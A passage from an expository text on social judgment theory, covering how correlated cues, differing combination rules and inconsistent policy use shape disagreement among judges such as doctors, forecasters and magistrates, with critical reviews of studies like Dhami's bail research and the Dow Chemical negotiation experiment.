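| | Uncorrelated cues | Cues correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy similarity (G) | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Agreement (r_A) | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Neither doctor has changed a single weight. Only the patients are different.

Subtracting Boyd's equation from Ames's leaves 0.6 × (age − medicines), so the two policies give different scores only when a patient's age and number of medicines differ, measured in standard deviations from the average. For a patient two standard deviations above average on both, with an average number of ulcers, both policies give a score of 2. For an otherwise identical patient whose number of medicines is two standard deviations below average, Ames's policy gives 1.2 and Boyd's gives −1.2. Patients like the second are much rarer when age and number of medicines are positively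 correlated.

### False agreement

Two people can reach similar judgements by different policies because the cues overlap, which Hammond and his colleagues called *false agreement*. The agreement is false only in that it wrongly suggests the two people think alike. Their judgements really are similar, and for routine patients that may be all a clinic needs.

Problems arise in unusual cases. A hospital that compared Ames and Boyd on a few hundred ordinary patients might treat them as interchangeable until they disagreed about an old patient who took no other medicines. The disagreement might surprise the doctors too. People learn about each other's policies largely by disagreeing, and Dhami and Mumpower point out that false agreement hinders this learning.

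Stewart and colleagues found the same thing among the hail forecasters. Agreement between pairs of forecasters ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 for hail of any size, higher than you would expect from the different weights they gave the cues. The six cues were all positively correlated with one another, and the largest correlation was 0.62.

The published numbers allow a rough check on forecasters E and F, who had some of the least similar weights. Their weights and the correlations between the cues give a G of about 0.93. With uncorrelated cues the same weights would give about 0.67. E's cognitive control was about 0.94 and F's about 0.91, so the equation predicts an agreement of 0.80, close to the 0.77 that Stewart and colleagues observed. Without the overlap between cues, the predicted agreement would fall to 0.57. (The check is only rough because the published correlations are between the original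 cues, while the weights belong to the curved versions.)

Stewart and colleagues concluded that experts may agree when their agreement is least needed. Forecasters who weight cues differently will disagree mainly about the few storms in which some cues indicate hail and others do not, and these are also the hardest storms to forecast. Patient 19 could be such a case, because her youth counted in favour of chemotherapy and the absence of cancer in her lymph nodes counted against it.

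### How close people's weights are to the right ones

Lens-model studies usually compare people with the environment, not with each other. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined the results of 78 papers covering 259 tasks and nearly 320,000 judgements. The journal version (2008) covers 249 tasks. In these studies, G is the correlation between the predictions of a person's fitted policy and those of the best equation for the criterion. It measures how well the person's weights work in that environment.

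In the 2007 version, G had a mean of 0.81 and a median of 0.91, and cognitive control averaged 0.80. The judgements correlated 0.55 with the criterion on average, almost the same as in the later version. The limited predictability of the tasks and the judges' failure to follow their own policies consistently both contribute to the gap between 0.81 and 0.55.

People whose policies are all close to the same target must have fairly similar policies. If two people's policies each correlate 0.91 with the best equation (G = 0.91), they must correlate at least 0.66 with one another. This minimum drops quickly as G falls. The average G was 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues, compared with 0.88 in simpler ones, and two people who each score 0.71 could have policies that are almost uncorrelated. Every field study in the collection had more than three cues, so the high overall average is weak evidence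 of how similar professionals' weights are.

Experience seems to help less than one might expect. In 1964 Hammond and colleagues reanalysed a study of clinicians who had predicted the IQs of 30 patients from ten Rorschach scores. The groups differed only in their weights, which were closer to the right ones in the more expert groups. Karelaia and Hogarth did not find this pattern across all their tasks. Experts had a lower average G than novices (0.68 against 0.83), but they also faced less predictable tasks. After allowing for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found no effect of expertise on G, though experts applied their policies more consistently.

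They also found that G was lower where cues were correlated, averaging 0.89 in tasks with uncorrelated cues and 0.76 in those with highly correlated cues. Some difference remained after they allowed for the number of cues. Correlation raised G from 0.57 to 0.90 in the worked example, but that example kept both doctors' weights fixed, whereas real people choose theirs. When cues overlap, poor weights still produce fairly good answers, so people may have little reason to correct them. Brehmer's 1976 review of experiments on pairs also found that two people working together on a task with correlated cues ended up with less similar policies.

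The data are limited in what they can show about disagreement. Karelaia and Hogarth left out the experiments on conflict, which compare one person's judgements with another's. They also had to use each study's averages, since few papers reported results for individuals. Two studies with the same average G could differ greatly in how much their participants' weights varied.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) also objected, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, that earlier meta-analyses had not corrected for flaws such as measurement error, which tends to weaken correlations. When they applied such corrections to 31 studies with 1,151 participants, the estimates for the components of the lens model rose and the studies' results looked more alike. The uncorrected figures are therefore probably a little too low.

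### Whether people know their own weights

Asking people for their weights would be quicker than fitting an equation to dozens of judgements. Dhami and Ayton asked their judges to rank the nine cues by importance after the last case. Researchers can compare such answers directly with the fitted weights, or test which of the two better predicts the person's judgements.

In these comparisons, people have not described their own use of information well. Todd's clinicians could not accurately state the weights they had used, and Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher reported a similar result in 1970. The hail forecasters all said they combined the cues in complicated, interacting ways, yet simple sums closely reproduced their forecasts.

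One of those forecasters had described his reasoning at unusual length, and his descriptions became the 250 rules of HAIL, a computer program meant to diagnose hailstorms as he did. Stewart and colleagues found that the fitted equation, a sum of six cues, reproduced his forecasts better than HAIL did. The comparison put HAIL at some disadvantage, because the program sorted storms into five categories that the researchers had to convert into probabilities.

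Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested self-insight with a method called *policy recognition*. They fitted a policy, expressed as a set of cue weights, to each participant and later asked that person to pick it out from among other people's policies. Dhami and Mumpower report that people were quite successful at this, and they take it as evidence of more self-insight than earlier studies had found.

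The two results are compatible, because recognising a policy takes less knowledge than stating its weights. Forecaster F could pick out the right policy from the table above by knowing only that rotation came first. Stating the weights requires a number for every cue, and most people never have to think about cues that way. The difficulty of the recognition test also depends on the other policies shown, so F would have more trouble if everyone else in the group relied on rotation too.

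In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors had to pick out two versions of their own prescribing policy from among those of their colleagues: the policy they had stated and an equation that researchers had fitted to their decisions. They were no better at recognising their stated policy than the equation.

A mismatch between stated and fitted weights does not always mean that the person is wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare the policy a researcher infers from judgements with the judge's own description of it. Either can be wrong. The fitted weights may be inaccurate because there were too few cases or the equation had the wrong form.

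Correlated cues make the comparison harder. Suppose Ames's fitted weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, but Ames claims to use the reverse, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If the cues are correlated at 0.6, the same arithmetic as before shows that predictions from the two sets of weights correlate at 0.90. Ames therefore appears to have good self-insight if we compare only the predictions, but poor self-insight if we compare only the weights.

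When two people disagree, statements like "I mainly go by age" are worth hearing, but they may not accurately describe how each person weighs the evidence. A better test is to have both people judge a dozen cases in which age and the other cues point in different directions.

### When fitted weights mislead

Overlapping cues hide differences in policy and also make the weights hard to estimate. If old patients nearly always take many medicines, few patients in the data can show whether a doctor is reacting to age or to the number of medicines. With three cues correlated at 0.6, the margin of error around each weight is about a third wider than with uncorrelated cues, other things being equal. At 0.9, it is about 2.6 times as wide. A researcher could then estimate quite different weights for two doctors who use the same ones. For this reason, Stewart and colleagues warned readers to interpret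 their forecasters' weights with caution.

The choice of cases affects weights in other ways. A standardised weight depends on how much the cue varies across the cases, so the same doctor will seem to care less about age if all the patients are between 60 and 65. A similar problem arises when a person's response to a cue is not linear. An oncologist who reacts to Ki67 only once it passes 30% will give it a weight of zero if all the patients are below that level, and a large weight if some are below and some above. If two people have judged different sets of cases, a difference between their weights may therefore come from the cases.

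The equation can also get the weights wrong if the researcher leaves out a cue. If a doctor relies on how frail patients look and the equation omits frailty, it will give some of frailty's weight to age, because frail patients tend to be old. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C, which can be a sign of unrecorded cues, averaged 0.13 in studies where people had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 in studies where the researchers supplied them. In tasks with more than three cues, the people who had to find their own also had weights better suited to the task.

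A fixed set of weights may be the wrong way to describe how people make judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that an equation with one weight per cue cannot capture the substitution of one cue for another that Brunswik described.

Researchers can avoid overlapping cues by inventing cases in which the cues are uncorrelated. This separates the weights cleanly, but it also creates cases that hardly ever occur, because the set must include as many 90-year-olds on no medication as on ten. People may judge such patients differently from real ones. The measured agreement will also be lower than in practice, as it was for Ames and Boyd.

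Brunswik wanted experiments to use *representative design*, in which the cases have the same range and the same correlations between cues as cases in ordinary life. Few researchers have followed him. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory studies used uncorrelated cues, while none of the field studies did. Hammond promoted representative design all his life, but he admitted in 1996 that he had not always used it himself and wrote that he would have become "isolated and ostracized" if he had.

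Invented cases with uncorrelated cues are better for estimating each person's weights, and real cases are better for finding out how the cues are correlated in practice. A researcher can put these weights and correlations into the formula for G to predict how similar two people's judgements will be in ordinary work. The prediction depends on people weighting the cues in the same way in both kinds of case, which the researcher can check by asking them to judge some real cases as well.

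Even careful experiments of this kind usually start with cues that someone has extracted from the raw evidence. In the hail study, one meteorologist had read the radar images beforehand, so the forecasters all received the same value for rotation. Hammond and Lusk also report research in which forecasters judged the chance of a microburst, a sudden and dangerous downdraught, after reading the cues from the display themselves. These forecasters agreed less about that chance than forecasters who had received the values, and their agreement on the cue they considered most important was close to zero. Two forecasters who read the cues themselves could weight them identically and still reach different conclusions, because they would be applying the weights to different values.

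## Different rules for combining information

Two people can read the same values, agree about which cues matter most, and still reach opposite conclusions because they combine the cues differently. Suppose Ames and Boyd have to choose between two applicants, Cole and Diaz, for a junior post at their clinic. They have scores from 1 to 9 for each applicant's medical knowledge, practical skill and communication, and they agree that the three matter in that order. Cole scored 9, 9 and 2, and Diaz scored 6, 6 and 6. Ames prefers Cole, while Boyd prefers Diaz.

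### Five common rules

The table applies five organising principles to the two applicants. In the formulas, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are an applicant's three scores and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. The results for adding and averaging use equal weights.

| Rule | Procedure | Cole (9, 9, 2) | Diaz (6, 6, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ | 20 | 18 | Cole |
| Averaging | (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) | 6.7 | 6 | Cole |
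| Multiplying | x₁ × x₂ × x₃ | 162 | 216 | Diaz |
| Minimum on every cue | Accept only if every score is at least 5 | Fails | Passes | Diaz |
| First cue that discriminates | Compare the most important cue, and go to the next only if it is tied | 9 | 6 | Cole |

Adding and averaging are *compensatory* rules, meaning that a high score on one cue can make up for a low score on another. The minimum rule is *non-compensatory*, because no score in the other two subjects can make up for Cole's 2 in communication. The first-cue rule is also non-compensatory, because someone who follows it would still choose Cole if Cole had scored 9, 1 and 1. Multiplying allows some compensation, but a very low score greatly reduces the product, so Cole loses to Diaz despite having the highest possible marks in knowledge and skill.

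The opposite of the minimum rule requires only one strong score. The oncologist who reacts to any single alarming feature is using it.

Adding and averaging always put applicants in the same order if everyone has a score on every cue, but they can differ when a file is incomplete. Suppose Cole's communication score is missing at first and then arrives as a 6. Someone who adds sees Cole's total rise from 18 to 24, while someone who averages sees his average fall from 9 to 8. The two could therefore disagree about whether a mildly good reference helps or hurts an applicant.

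Adding with different weights cannot explain why Ames and Boyd disagree if they both keep to the order of importance they agreed on. Equal weights favour Diaz as much as that order allows, and Cole still wins by 20 to 18. Any extra weight on knowledge or skill increases Cole's lead. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, Cole wins by 47 to 36.

Boyd could still choose Diaz by adding scores if the function form were curved, so that the difference between a 2 and a 6 counted for much more than the difference between a 6 and a 9. Multiplying scores ranks applicants in the same order as adding the logarithms of the scores. Hammond listed function form and organising principle as separate sources of conflict, but sometimes either one can explain the same judgements.

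### One reason or many: the bail study

Dhami and Ayton (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, used the bail cases described earlier to test whether magistrates weigh all the evidence. Dhami (2001) gives the details in a doctoral thesis of the same name. The 81 magistrates sat in England and Wales, and all but a few legally qualified professionals were lay people. Dhami fitted rules to each magistrate's decisions on 27 of the cases and tested the rules on the seven set aside.

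Dhami wanted to compare a simple rule with regression, but estimated that regression on nine cues would need at least 122 cases. In a pilot, law students were willing to do only about 40. Dhami therefore used two simpler ways of adding up the cues, which earlier research had found closely approximated regression. Dhami also simplified the decisions by treating unconditional bail as lenient and both conditional bail and custody as punitive.

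The three rules worked as follows:

- **Weighted adding.** Give each cue a weight based on how often the magistrate was punitive when it counted against the defendant. Add the weights of the cues that count against this defendant, and predict a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold.
- **Counting.** Do the same, but give every cue a weight of 1.
- **The Matching Heuristic.** Check the cue that best signals a punitive decision by this magistrate. If it counts against the defendant, predict a punitive decision and stop. Otherwise check the next cue, up to a fixed limit, and predict leniency if none counts against the defendant.

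For each magistrate, Dhami set the Matching Heuristic's limit on cues to the number that best fitted the 27 cases. The best limit was one cue for 75% of the magistrates, two for 21% and three for the rest.

The rules made different predictions about one magistrate's decision in the third case. The defendant was an 18-year-old Asian man with no previous convictions, a good bail record and strong ties to the community, but the charge was fairly serious. Weighted adding gave him 2.84 points against a threshold of 3.52, and counting gave him 4 against a threshold of 5.89, so both predicted leniency. The Matching Heuristic for this magistrate used only the seriousness of the offence, so it predicted the punitive decision that the magistrate made.

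Over all the magistrates, the average percentages of decisions that each rule predicted correctly were:

| Rule | 27 cases used for fitting | 7 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Heuristic | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| Weighted adding | 73.6% | 59.3% |
| Counting | 69.4% | 63.0% |

Dhami concluded that the Matching Heuristic described the magistrates best. It is a plausible way to decide in a busy court. In one session Dhami timed, hearings averaged just over three minutes. But the heuristic's lead over weighted adding on the new cases was less than half a case out of seven. That difference was statistically significant when Dhami compared the two rules directly, but not in a test of all three together.

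The percentages are also less impressive than they look. Dhami took 50% as the level expected by chance, but some magistrates made the same kind of decision in most cases. One gave unconditional bail in only 2 of the 27 cases, so always guessing "punitive" would correctly predict 93% of that magistrate's decisions.

The comparison also put weighted adding at a disadvantage, because Dhami's method gave a substantial weight even to a cue that made no difference. If a magistrate was punitive in 60% of cases whatever the defendant's age, age would get a weight of about 0.6, whereas regression would give it a weight near zero. The magistrate in the example had weights between 0.67 and 0.78 for all nine cues, although seriousness alone was enough for the Matching Heuristic. The results therefore do not show that a one-reason rule predicts decisions better than regression would.

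In *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, Bröder (2002) applied the same procedure to simulated data and found that the conclusions it led to were not valid. He objected more generally that researchers can go wrong when they compare how well models fit without formal criteria for estimating each model's settings.

Dhami also found that the Matching Heuristic was better at modelling the decisions of benches of magistrates in real cases in two courts. Researchers who later modelled experienced practitioners' decisions did not reproduce this advantage, but they found that the heuristic fitted nearly as well as weighing the cues, while using only a fraction of them.

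### What the bail study implies about disagreement

Between 5% and 50% of magistrates departed from the most common decision in each of the 27 cases. They all had the same written information, so differences between the cases cannot explain the disagreement. Magistrates from the same court also disagreed, so local custom cannot fully explain it either.

According to the Matching Heuristic model, the magistrates relied on different cues. About 22% used the seriousness of the offence, 20% used the prosecution's request and 17% used the defendant's gender, and fewer than a quarter used any one cue. If one magistrate decides by seriousness and another by the prosecution's request, better evidence about the defendant's community ties will not make their decisions more alike, because neither uses it.

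However, relying on different cues is a difference in weights, not in organising principles, because a cue that a magistrate ignores has a weight of zero. Dhami found that different rules fitted different magistrates best, but for 57 of the 81 magistrates, the best-fitting rule or tie between rules changed from the original cases to the new ones. The study therefore supports the claim that magistrates relied on different information more strongly than the claim that they combined it by different rules. With only 27 cases per magistrate, it is also uncertain which cue a particular magistrate relied on.

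### Why a good linear fit does not reveal the rule

A linear equation can produce the same choices as many other rules. Suppose Ames adds the applicants' scores with weights of 100, 10 and 1, so that Cole gets 992 and Diaz gets 666. The first score on which two applicants differ then always decides between them, just as the first digit that differs decides which of two three-digit numbers is larger. Ames would make the same choices as someone who followed the first-cue rule without adding anything.

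A linear model can reproduce the Matching Heuristic when every cue is a yes or no. If a magistrate is punitive whenever either of two cues counts against the defendant, a researcher can predict every decision by adding one point for each cue that does so and setting the threshold for a punitive decision at one point. Raising the threshold to two points reproduces a rule that requires both cues. Dhami argued that no linear model can reproduce the heuristic when it checks more than one cue, but this is true only of some cues with several levels.

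A linear equation may come close to imitating a rule even when it cannot match it exactly. Suppose Boyd rates many applicants by multiplying their three scores and never makes a mistake. If the scores are uncorrelated and every value from 1 to 9 is equally common, the best linear equation will have a correlation of 0.88 with Boyd's ratings. It will account for 77% of the variation in them, about as much as weighted sums explained in the judgements of the least predictable of the 32 paediatricians who judged ear infections. A researcher could easily conclude from this that Boyd adds the scores.

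Hammond's view of regression changed. Dhami and Mumpower report that in 1955 he claimed only to have shown that "some probability model" could describe clinicians' judgements. By 1964, he and his colleagues wrote that the clinicians' inferences were "nearly identical" to multiple regression in both function and content. They expected later studies to find only small differences between the equation and any person's thinking. In 1996 he called his overemphasis on regression a "sin of commission".

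In a 1979 complaint about misunderstandings of regression, Brehmer also defended its use. He argued that researchers in Hammond's tradition use it to test hypotheses about weights, function forms, combination rules and predictability. On this view, an additive equation is a hypothesis that the data can contradict.

Whether this defence succeeds depends on what researchers test. A high correlation between an additive equation and a person's judgements is weak evidence that the person is adding, because people who multiply can produce one too. A better test is to change one cue and see whether its effect depends on the others. Suppose an applicant's communication score rises from 2 to 5. For someone who adds with equal weights, the total rises by 3 whatever the other two scores are. For someone who multiplies, it rises by 243 if the other scores are both 9, but by only 27 if they are both 3.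 For someone who requires at least 5 on every cue, the applicant now passes if the other scores are both 9, but still fails if they are both 3.

In a regression, researchers can look for such differences by adding a term for the product of two cues. Dhami cites earlier studies in which these terms added little to the fit, even when people claimed to combine cues in complicated ways. This is better evidence for adding than a good linear fit alone, but the test works only if the cases include enough combinations of cues. Dhami chose the 27 bail cases to estimate the separate effect of each cue, so they could not show whether the effect of one cue depended on another.

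### Comparing weights across different rules

Mumpower and Stewart's condition that experts share an organising principle matters even when the experts' fitted weights are identical. Suppose Ames rates applicants by adding their scores with equal weights, and Boyd rates them by their lowest score. Both apply their rules perfectly to the same large set of applicants, whose scores are again uncorrelated and evenly spread.

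Boyd's rule treats the three cues alike, so a linear equation fitted to Boyd's ratings will give them equal weights, as the equation for Ames does. The two equations' predictions will correlate perfectly, so policy similarity (G) will be 1. But Ames and Boyd still disagree about Cole and Diaz, and their actual ratings correlate only 0.77. A researcher who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that Ames and Boyd think the same way.

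The two-judge equation attributes this disagreement to cognitive control. Ames has a control of 1 and Boyd has 0.77, so the equation gives an agreement of 1 × 1 × 0.77. This makes Boyd look like a careless version of Ames. But Boyd has followed a different rule without error, so telling Boyd to be more careful would not reduce the disagreement.

Repeated cases would reveal the mistake, because Boyd would give the same applicant the same rating every time.

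The researcher could also ask Boyd whether any scores in knowledge and skill would make up for a 2 in communication. If Boyd says no, the doctors are unlikely to settle the dispute by further discussing how much communication matters, and should instead discuss whether the post needs a minimum standard for it. Boyd's answer still needs checking against Boyd's choices, because people can misjudge what drives their decisions. Of the 61 magistrates whose decisions Dhami modelled with a single cue, only 13 had ranked that cue as the most important.

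## Inconsistent use of one's own rule

Ames and Boyd could rate patients' risk of a stomach bleed by the same rule, giving each cue the same weight, and still disagree because they apply the rule inconsistently. Hammond and Grassia called this *false disagreement*. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes it as disagreement in practice between people who agree in principle.

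The effect can be large. Suppose the doctors' fitted policies are identical (G = 1), their leftovers are unrelated (C = 0) and each has a cognitive control of 0.8. By the two-judge equation, their agreement is 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two doctors who follow their policies perfectly, but whose policies correlate only 0.64, would agree equally well. If both doctors' ratings have the same average and a standard deviation of 20 points, the differences between their ratings have a standard deviation of 17 points in both cases.

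Karelaia and Hogarth found an average control of 0.8 across their collection of lens-model studies. Two typical participants from those studies could therefore have identical policies and still disagree this much.

### Why researchers need repeated cases

Boyd's ratings of job applicants showed that low cognitive control can come from a stable rule that the fitted equation misses. Each row of the table describes a different way that agreement between Ames and Boyd could be 0.64. The last column gives the correlation between Ames's first and second ratings of the same patients.

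| How Ames and Boyd judge | G | Each doctor's R | Agreement | Ames's two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy, applied unevenly | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Different policies, applied perfectly | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Same fitted policy, plus stable habits that the equation misses | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |

If the doctors share a policy but apply it inconsistently, Ames's ratings differ from Boyd's just as much as they differ from Ames's own earlier ratings. Discussing how much ulcers matter would be pointless, because the doctors already agree about that. In the last row, Ames might always give an extra-high rating to patients who have both ulcers and kidney disease, while Boyd does so for patients who are both old and underweight. G, R and agreement are the same as in the first row, so only repeated cases can distinguish the two situations.

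Repeated cases also show how much of the variation in a person's judgements is random. Suppose Ames's control is 0.8 and the two sets of ratings correlate 0.85. The fitted policy accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation, and everything stable accounts for 85%. The policy has therefore missed a stable pattern that accounts for 21%, and the remaining 15% is inconsistency. By the same arithmetic, control (R) cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between repeated judgements.

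This calculation assumes that Ames does not remember the first rating. If Ames remembers and repeats it, the correlation will be too high. A long gap between the two ratings reduces this risk but gives Ames time to change policy, which would look like inconsistency.

Researchers do not always make this distinction. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, treat 1 − R² as a measure of inconsistency. For Boyd's ratings of job applicants, where control was 0.77, this measure would be 0.41 even though the ratings were perfectly consistent.

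In 1976 Roose and Doherty asked 16 managers of insurance agencies to judge 200 files on sales agents, each containing 66 cues. They fitted an equation to each manager's judgements and tested it on another 160 files. The correlations between prediction and judgement ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, which Doherty and colleagues take as a sign of low to moderate consistency. But an equation that used all 66 cues would have only about three files for each weight, so inaccurate weights could explain some of the poor prediction.

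Dhami and Mumpower report that when researchers have had participants judge the same cases twice, most participants' two sets of judgements correlate only moderately. Real inconsistency is therefore common, even if 1 − R² exaggerates it.

One way to remove inconsistency is to fit an equation to a person's judgements and use its predictions instead. Roose and Doherty did this in 1978 after a complaint that Bowling Green State University paid women on its faculty less than men. They asked 42 faculty members to assign salaries to 175 profiles that did not mention gender, including 25 repeats. They applied each person's equation to the records of 349 colleagues and compared the average predicted salary with the actual one. The comparison suggested a modest bias, and the university adjusted some salaries. The equations gave the same salary to the same record every time, but using them would also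 have discarded any stable and sensible pattern in a person's judgements that the equation did not capture.

### The conflict experiments

Inconsistency turned out to be central to Hammond's experiments on pairs. In the standard version, as Dhami and Olsson describe it, each participant first practises alone and learns the correct answer after each case. If the task is to predict how high a river will rise, one might practise on rivers where only rainfall matters, and the other on rivers where only snowmelt matters. The researchers then give the pair new cases in which both cues matter. For each case, the two participants judge privately, discuss the case, make a joint judgement, privately revise their own judgements and then learn the correct answer, if there is one.

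The difference between the two initial judgements measures the conflict. The private revision is useful because a person may accept a joint answer just to end the discussion. Someone whose revised judgement stays close to the joint answer has probably changed their mind, while someone who returns to their initial judgement has compromised only in public. Over a series of cases, researchers can also see whether each participant's judgements move towards the correct answers or towards the other participant's.

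The separate training lets researchers know the initial difference and control its size. In one variation, the new cases follow the rule that one participant has learned, so the other has to change theirs.

### Why disagreement outlasted different policies

Berndt Brehmer ran many of these experiments and reviewed the research in 1976. He found that participants' policies became more similar as they worked together. Their disagreement fell very little, however, because they also applied their policies less consistently. By the later cases, inconsistency accounted for more of the disagreement than differences in policy did.

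A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose two people begin with a policy similarity of 0.50, and each has a control of 0.95. Their agreement is 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.45. After many cases, their policy similarity has risen to 0.90, but each person's control has fallen to 0.72. Their agreement is now 0.90 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.47. Most of the difference in policy has gone, but the participants would hardly notice because their agreement has barely changed.

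Brehmer attributed the loss of control to people giving up their old policy faster than they learn to apply a new one. The participant who trained on rainfall soon realises that rainfall is not enough, and gives it less weight before working out how much to give snowmelt. In the meantime, the participant has no settled rule and makes quite different predictions for similar rivers.

People in these experiments seemed to change their policies mainly because they wanted to be right. If the task was highly predictable and one participant had learned the best policy, the other learned it from that person. If the task was less predictable, both began to abandon their policies, even the participant with the best one. Feedback then led that participant back to the best policy, and the other learned it too. Participants who had no feedback tended to compromise, because doing so reduced the conflict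 without causing any errors they could see.

In 1979 Andersson and Brehmer compared participants who learned alone with participants who learned with someone else, and found no difference in how the two groups' policies changed. This suggests that the correct answers may influence people more than their partners do.

Brehmer and Hammond thought that inconsistency could also make a conflict more hostile. Ames could eventually work out Boyd's policy, even if it differed from his own, as long as Boyd applied it reliably. But if Boyd's judgements vary for no visible reason, Ames will find no policy that explains them and may start to suspect a hidden motive. This explanation is plausible, but the records of judgements in these experiments can't confirm it.

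### Unpredictable tasks and curved relations

Brehmer found that people apply their policies less consistently in unpredictable tasks. Unpredictability already limits how accurate anyone can be, and the inconsistency takes people's accuracy further below that limit.

He suggested that people are inconsistent because they are trying to improve. Even someone with the best policy will make many errors in an unpredictable task, and may adjust the weights in response to each one. Each new answer is just as unreliable a guide, so the adjustments have no steady direction, and the person would do better to stop reacting to each error.

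Unpredictability therefore creates disagreement even among people with similar policies. In a 1983 experiment by Holzworth, pairs agreed more when the task was more predictable, but their policies were no more similar. Holzworth also brought in mediators, some with knowledge that matched the task, but they made no difference to agreement. We would expect this if the participants' problem was control, since explaining the right policy to people does not by itself help them apply it.

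People have similar trouble with curved relations. In 1965 Hammond and Summers gave people 100 cases in five blocks of 20. Each case had two cues, one with a straight-line relation to the criterion and one with a curved relation. Some participants were told nothing about the task in advance, some were told that one relation was straight and one curved, and some were also told which was which. Every group used the straight-line cue better than the curved one. Those who were told which cue was curved made the most accurate judgements and were the most likely to learn to use it.

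In later experiments, people also had difficulty applying a curved relation consistently once they knew it. In Brehmer's experiments on pairs, cues with curved relations lowered consistency without making the policies less similar. Some of that drop could be artificial if the fitted equations allowed only straight-line relations.

### Showing people their policies

If people cannot see their own policies, they may not notice when they depart from them. *Cognitive feedback* shows people how they use the cues, including their weights, function forms and cognitive control. It can also include the correct weights, where these exist, and other people's policies. Ordinary *outcome feedback* gives only the correct answer to each case.

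Todd and Hammond tested the technique in 1965 with eight blocks of 25 cases. After each block, some participants saw their accuracy, the weights they had used and how closely each cue was related to the criterion. Their judgements became significantly more accurate than those of participants who received only outcome feedback.

Later reviewers attribute most of the benefit to the information about the task. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor concluded in 1989 that showing people how they had judged did little unless they also learned how they should have judged. Karelaia and Hogarth reached a similar conclusion in 2008. In a 1976 experiment, Holzworth and Doherty found that adding outcome feedback to cognitive feedback could make performance worse.

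These findings are discouraging for people who disagree about a question with no known answer, since nobody can show them the correct weights. But they may still benefit from seeing each other's policies, because they can then discuss the differences directly.

In 1973, Hammond and Brehmer wrote an interactive computer program, first called COGNOGRAPH and later POLICY, that let two people display and compare their policies, change them, and see how each change would affect their disagreement. The program emphasised learning to apply a new policy consistently, which people had done poorly in the conflict experiments. According to Dhami and Olsson, who cite a 1988 review, nobody had tested whether it worked.

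### The Dow Chemical negotiations

The best-known attempt to use cognitive feedback in a real dispute followed a bitter three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971. Doherty and colleagues describe how Balke, Hammond and Meyer persuaded both sides to re-enact the negotiations. Three people from management and three from the union took part, including both chief negotiators, and the researchers treated them as three opposing pairs.

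The negotiators agreed that four issues had mattered: the length of the contract, the wage increase, the number and use of operators, and the number of strikers the company would take back. Five possible settlements on each issue made 625 possible contracts. The researchers chose 25 at random, and each negotiator rated them on a seven-point scale from recommending rejection to recommending acceptance. The negotiators also estimated how much weight they gave each issue and how much their counterpart gave it.

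The negotiators' stated weights did not closely match the weights fitted to their ratings. They also misunderstood what their counterparts wanted, although they had negotiated with them for years and were confident that they knew.

Two of the three pairs then saw graphs of the weights and function forms. All three pairs rated the contracts again and tried to agree on a joint rating for each. Dhami and Mumpower cite the study as evidence that cognitive feedback helps reduce conflict faster.

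The study is weak evidence for that claim. Only one pair went without the graphs, so any difference between that pair and the others could have come from their personalities. The strike was also over, so nobody lost anything by conceding a point. The finding that experienced negotiators misread each other is more persuasive because it does not depend on comparing the pairs. Even so, 25 ratings is a small number for estimating four weights, especially if some of the relations are curved. Balke, Hammond and Meyer concluded only that the technique "may be useful" for negotiation and mediation.

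The two sides in a pay dispute differ in what they want as well as in how they read the evidence. Even if each had perfectly understood the other's weights, the company would probably still have preferred a smaller wage increase than the union did. But the graphs could show possible trades, since a side that cares little about the length of the contract can concede it in return for something it values more.

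### Later tests of cognitive feedback

Later experiments with groups have produced mixed results. Harmon and Rohrbaugh (1990) compared groups of three to six people who saw one another's policies with groups whose members saw only their own or received no cognitive feedback. Sharing the policies increased agreement and made members' individual judgements more accurate, but not the groups' joint judgements. People who saw only their own policies did no better than those who saw none.

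Sengupta and Te'eni (1993) found that in three-person groups, cognitive feedback improved both individual and group cognitive control, meaning how consistently a judgement policy is applied. The members' policies grew more alike over time with or without feedback, and the feedback had no measurable effect on how much they differed.

In Reagan-Cirincione's 1994 study, groups of four or five were more accurate than their most accurate member, which is rare. The groups had a facilitator, a computer analyst and cognitive feedback, so it is unclear which of these was responsible. Feedback alone had not made the members more accurate before the group discussion. Harmon found in 1998 that a method built around the members' policies increased agreement, and attributed this to the structure it gave the discussion. The computer-generated feedback did not seem to be the reason.

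Even when feedback has an effect, people may not understand each other better. Dhir and Markman (1984) showed a married couple each other's policies. The husband became better at predicting his wife's judgements, but she became worse at predicting his. A single couple cannot show how often this happens.

Organisations have used the technique although these questions are unsettled. The US agency that regulates trucking companies found that its investigators were imposing different fines for identical violations. In 2005 it brought together investigators from across the country, who independently set fines for a series of cases. A team that included a co-author of the 2021 commentary then showed them how much they disagreed and how differently they weighted criteria such as culpability and previous conduct. After several rounds of discussion and field tests, the investigators agreed on a common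 policy, which the agency put into software on their laptops.

Doherty and colleagues present this as a success, and it probably did make fines more uniform. The software always calculates the same fine from the same entries, so it removes inconsistency at that stage, whether or not the investigators themselves have become more consistent. But investigators still have to judge how culpable a company is, and those who judge this differently will impose different fines.

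### Trained differences and real ones

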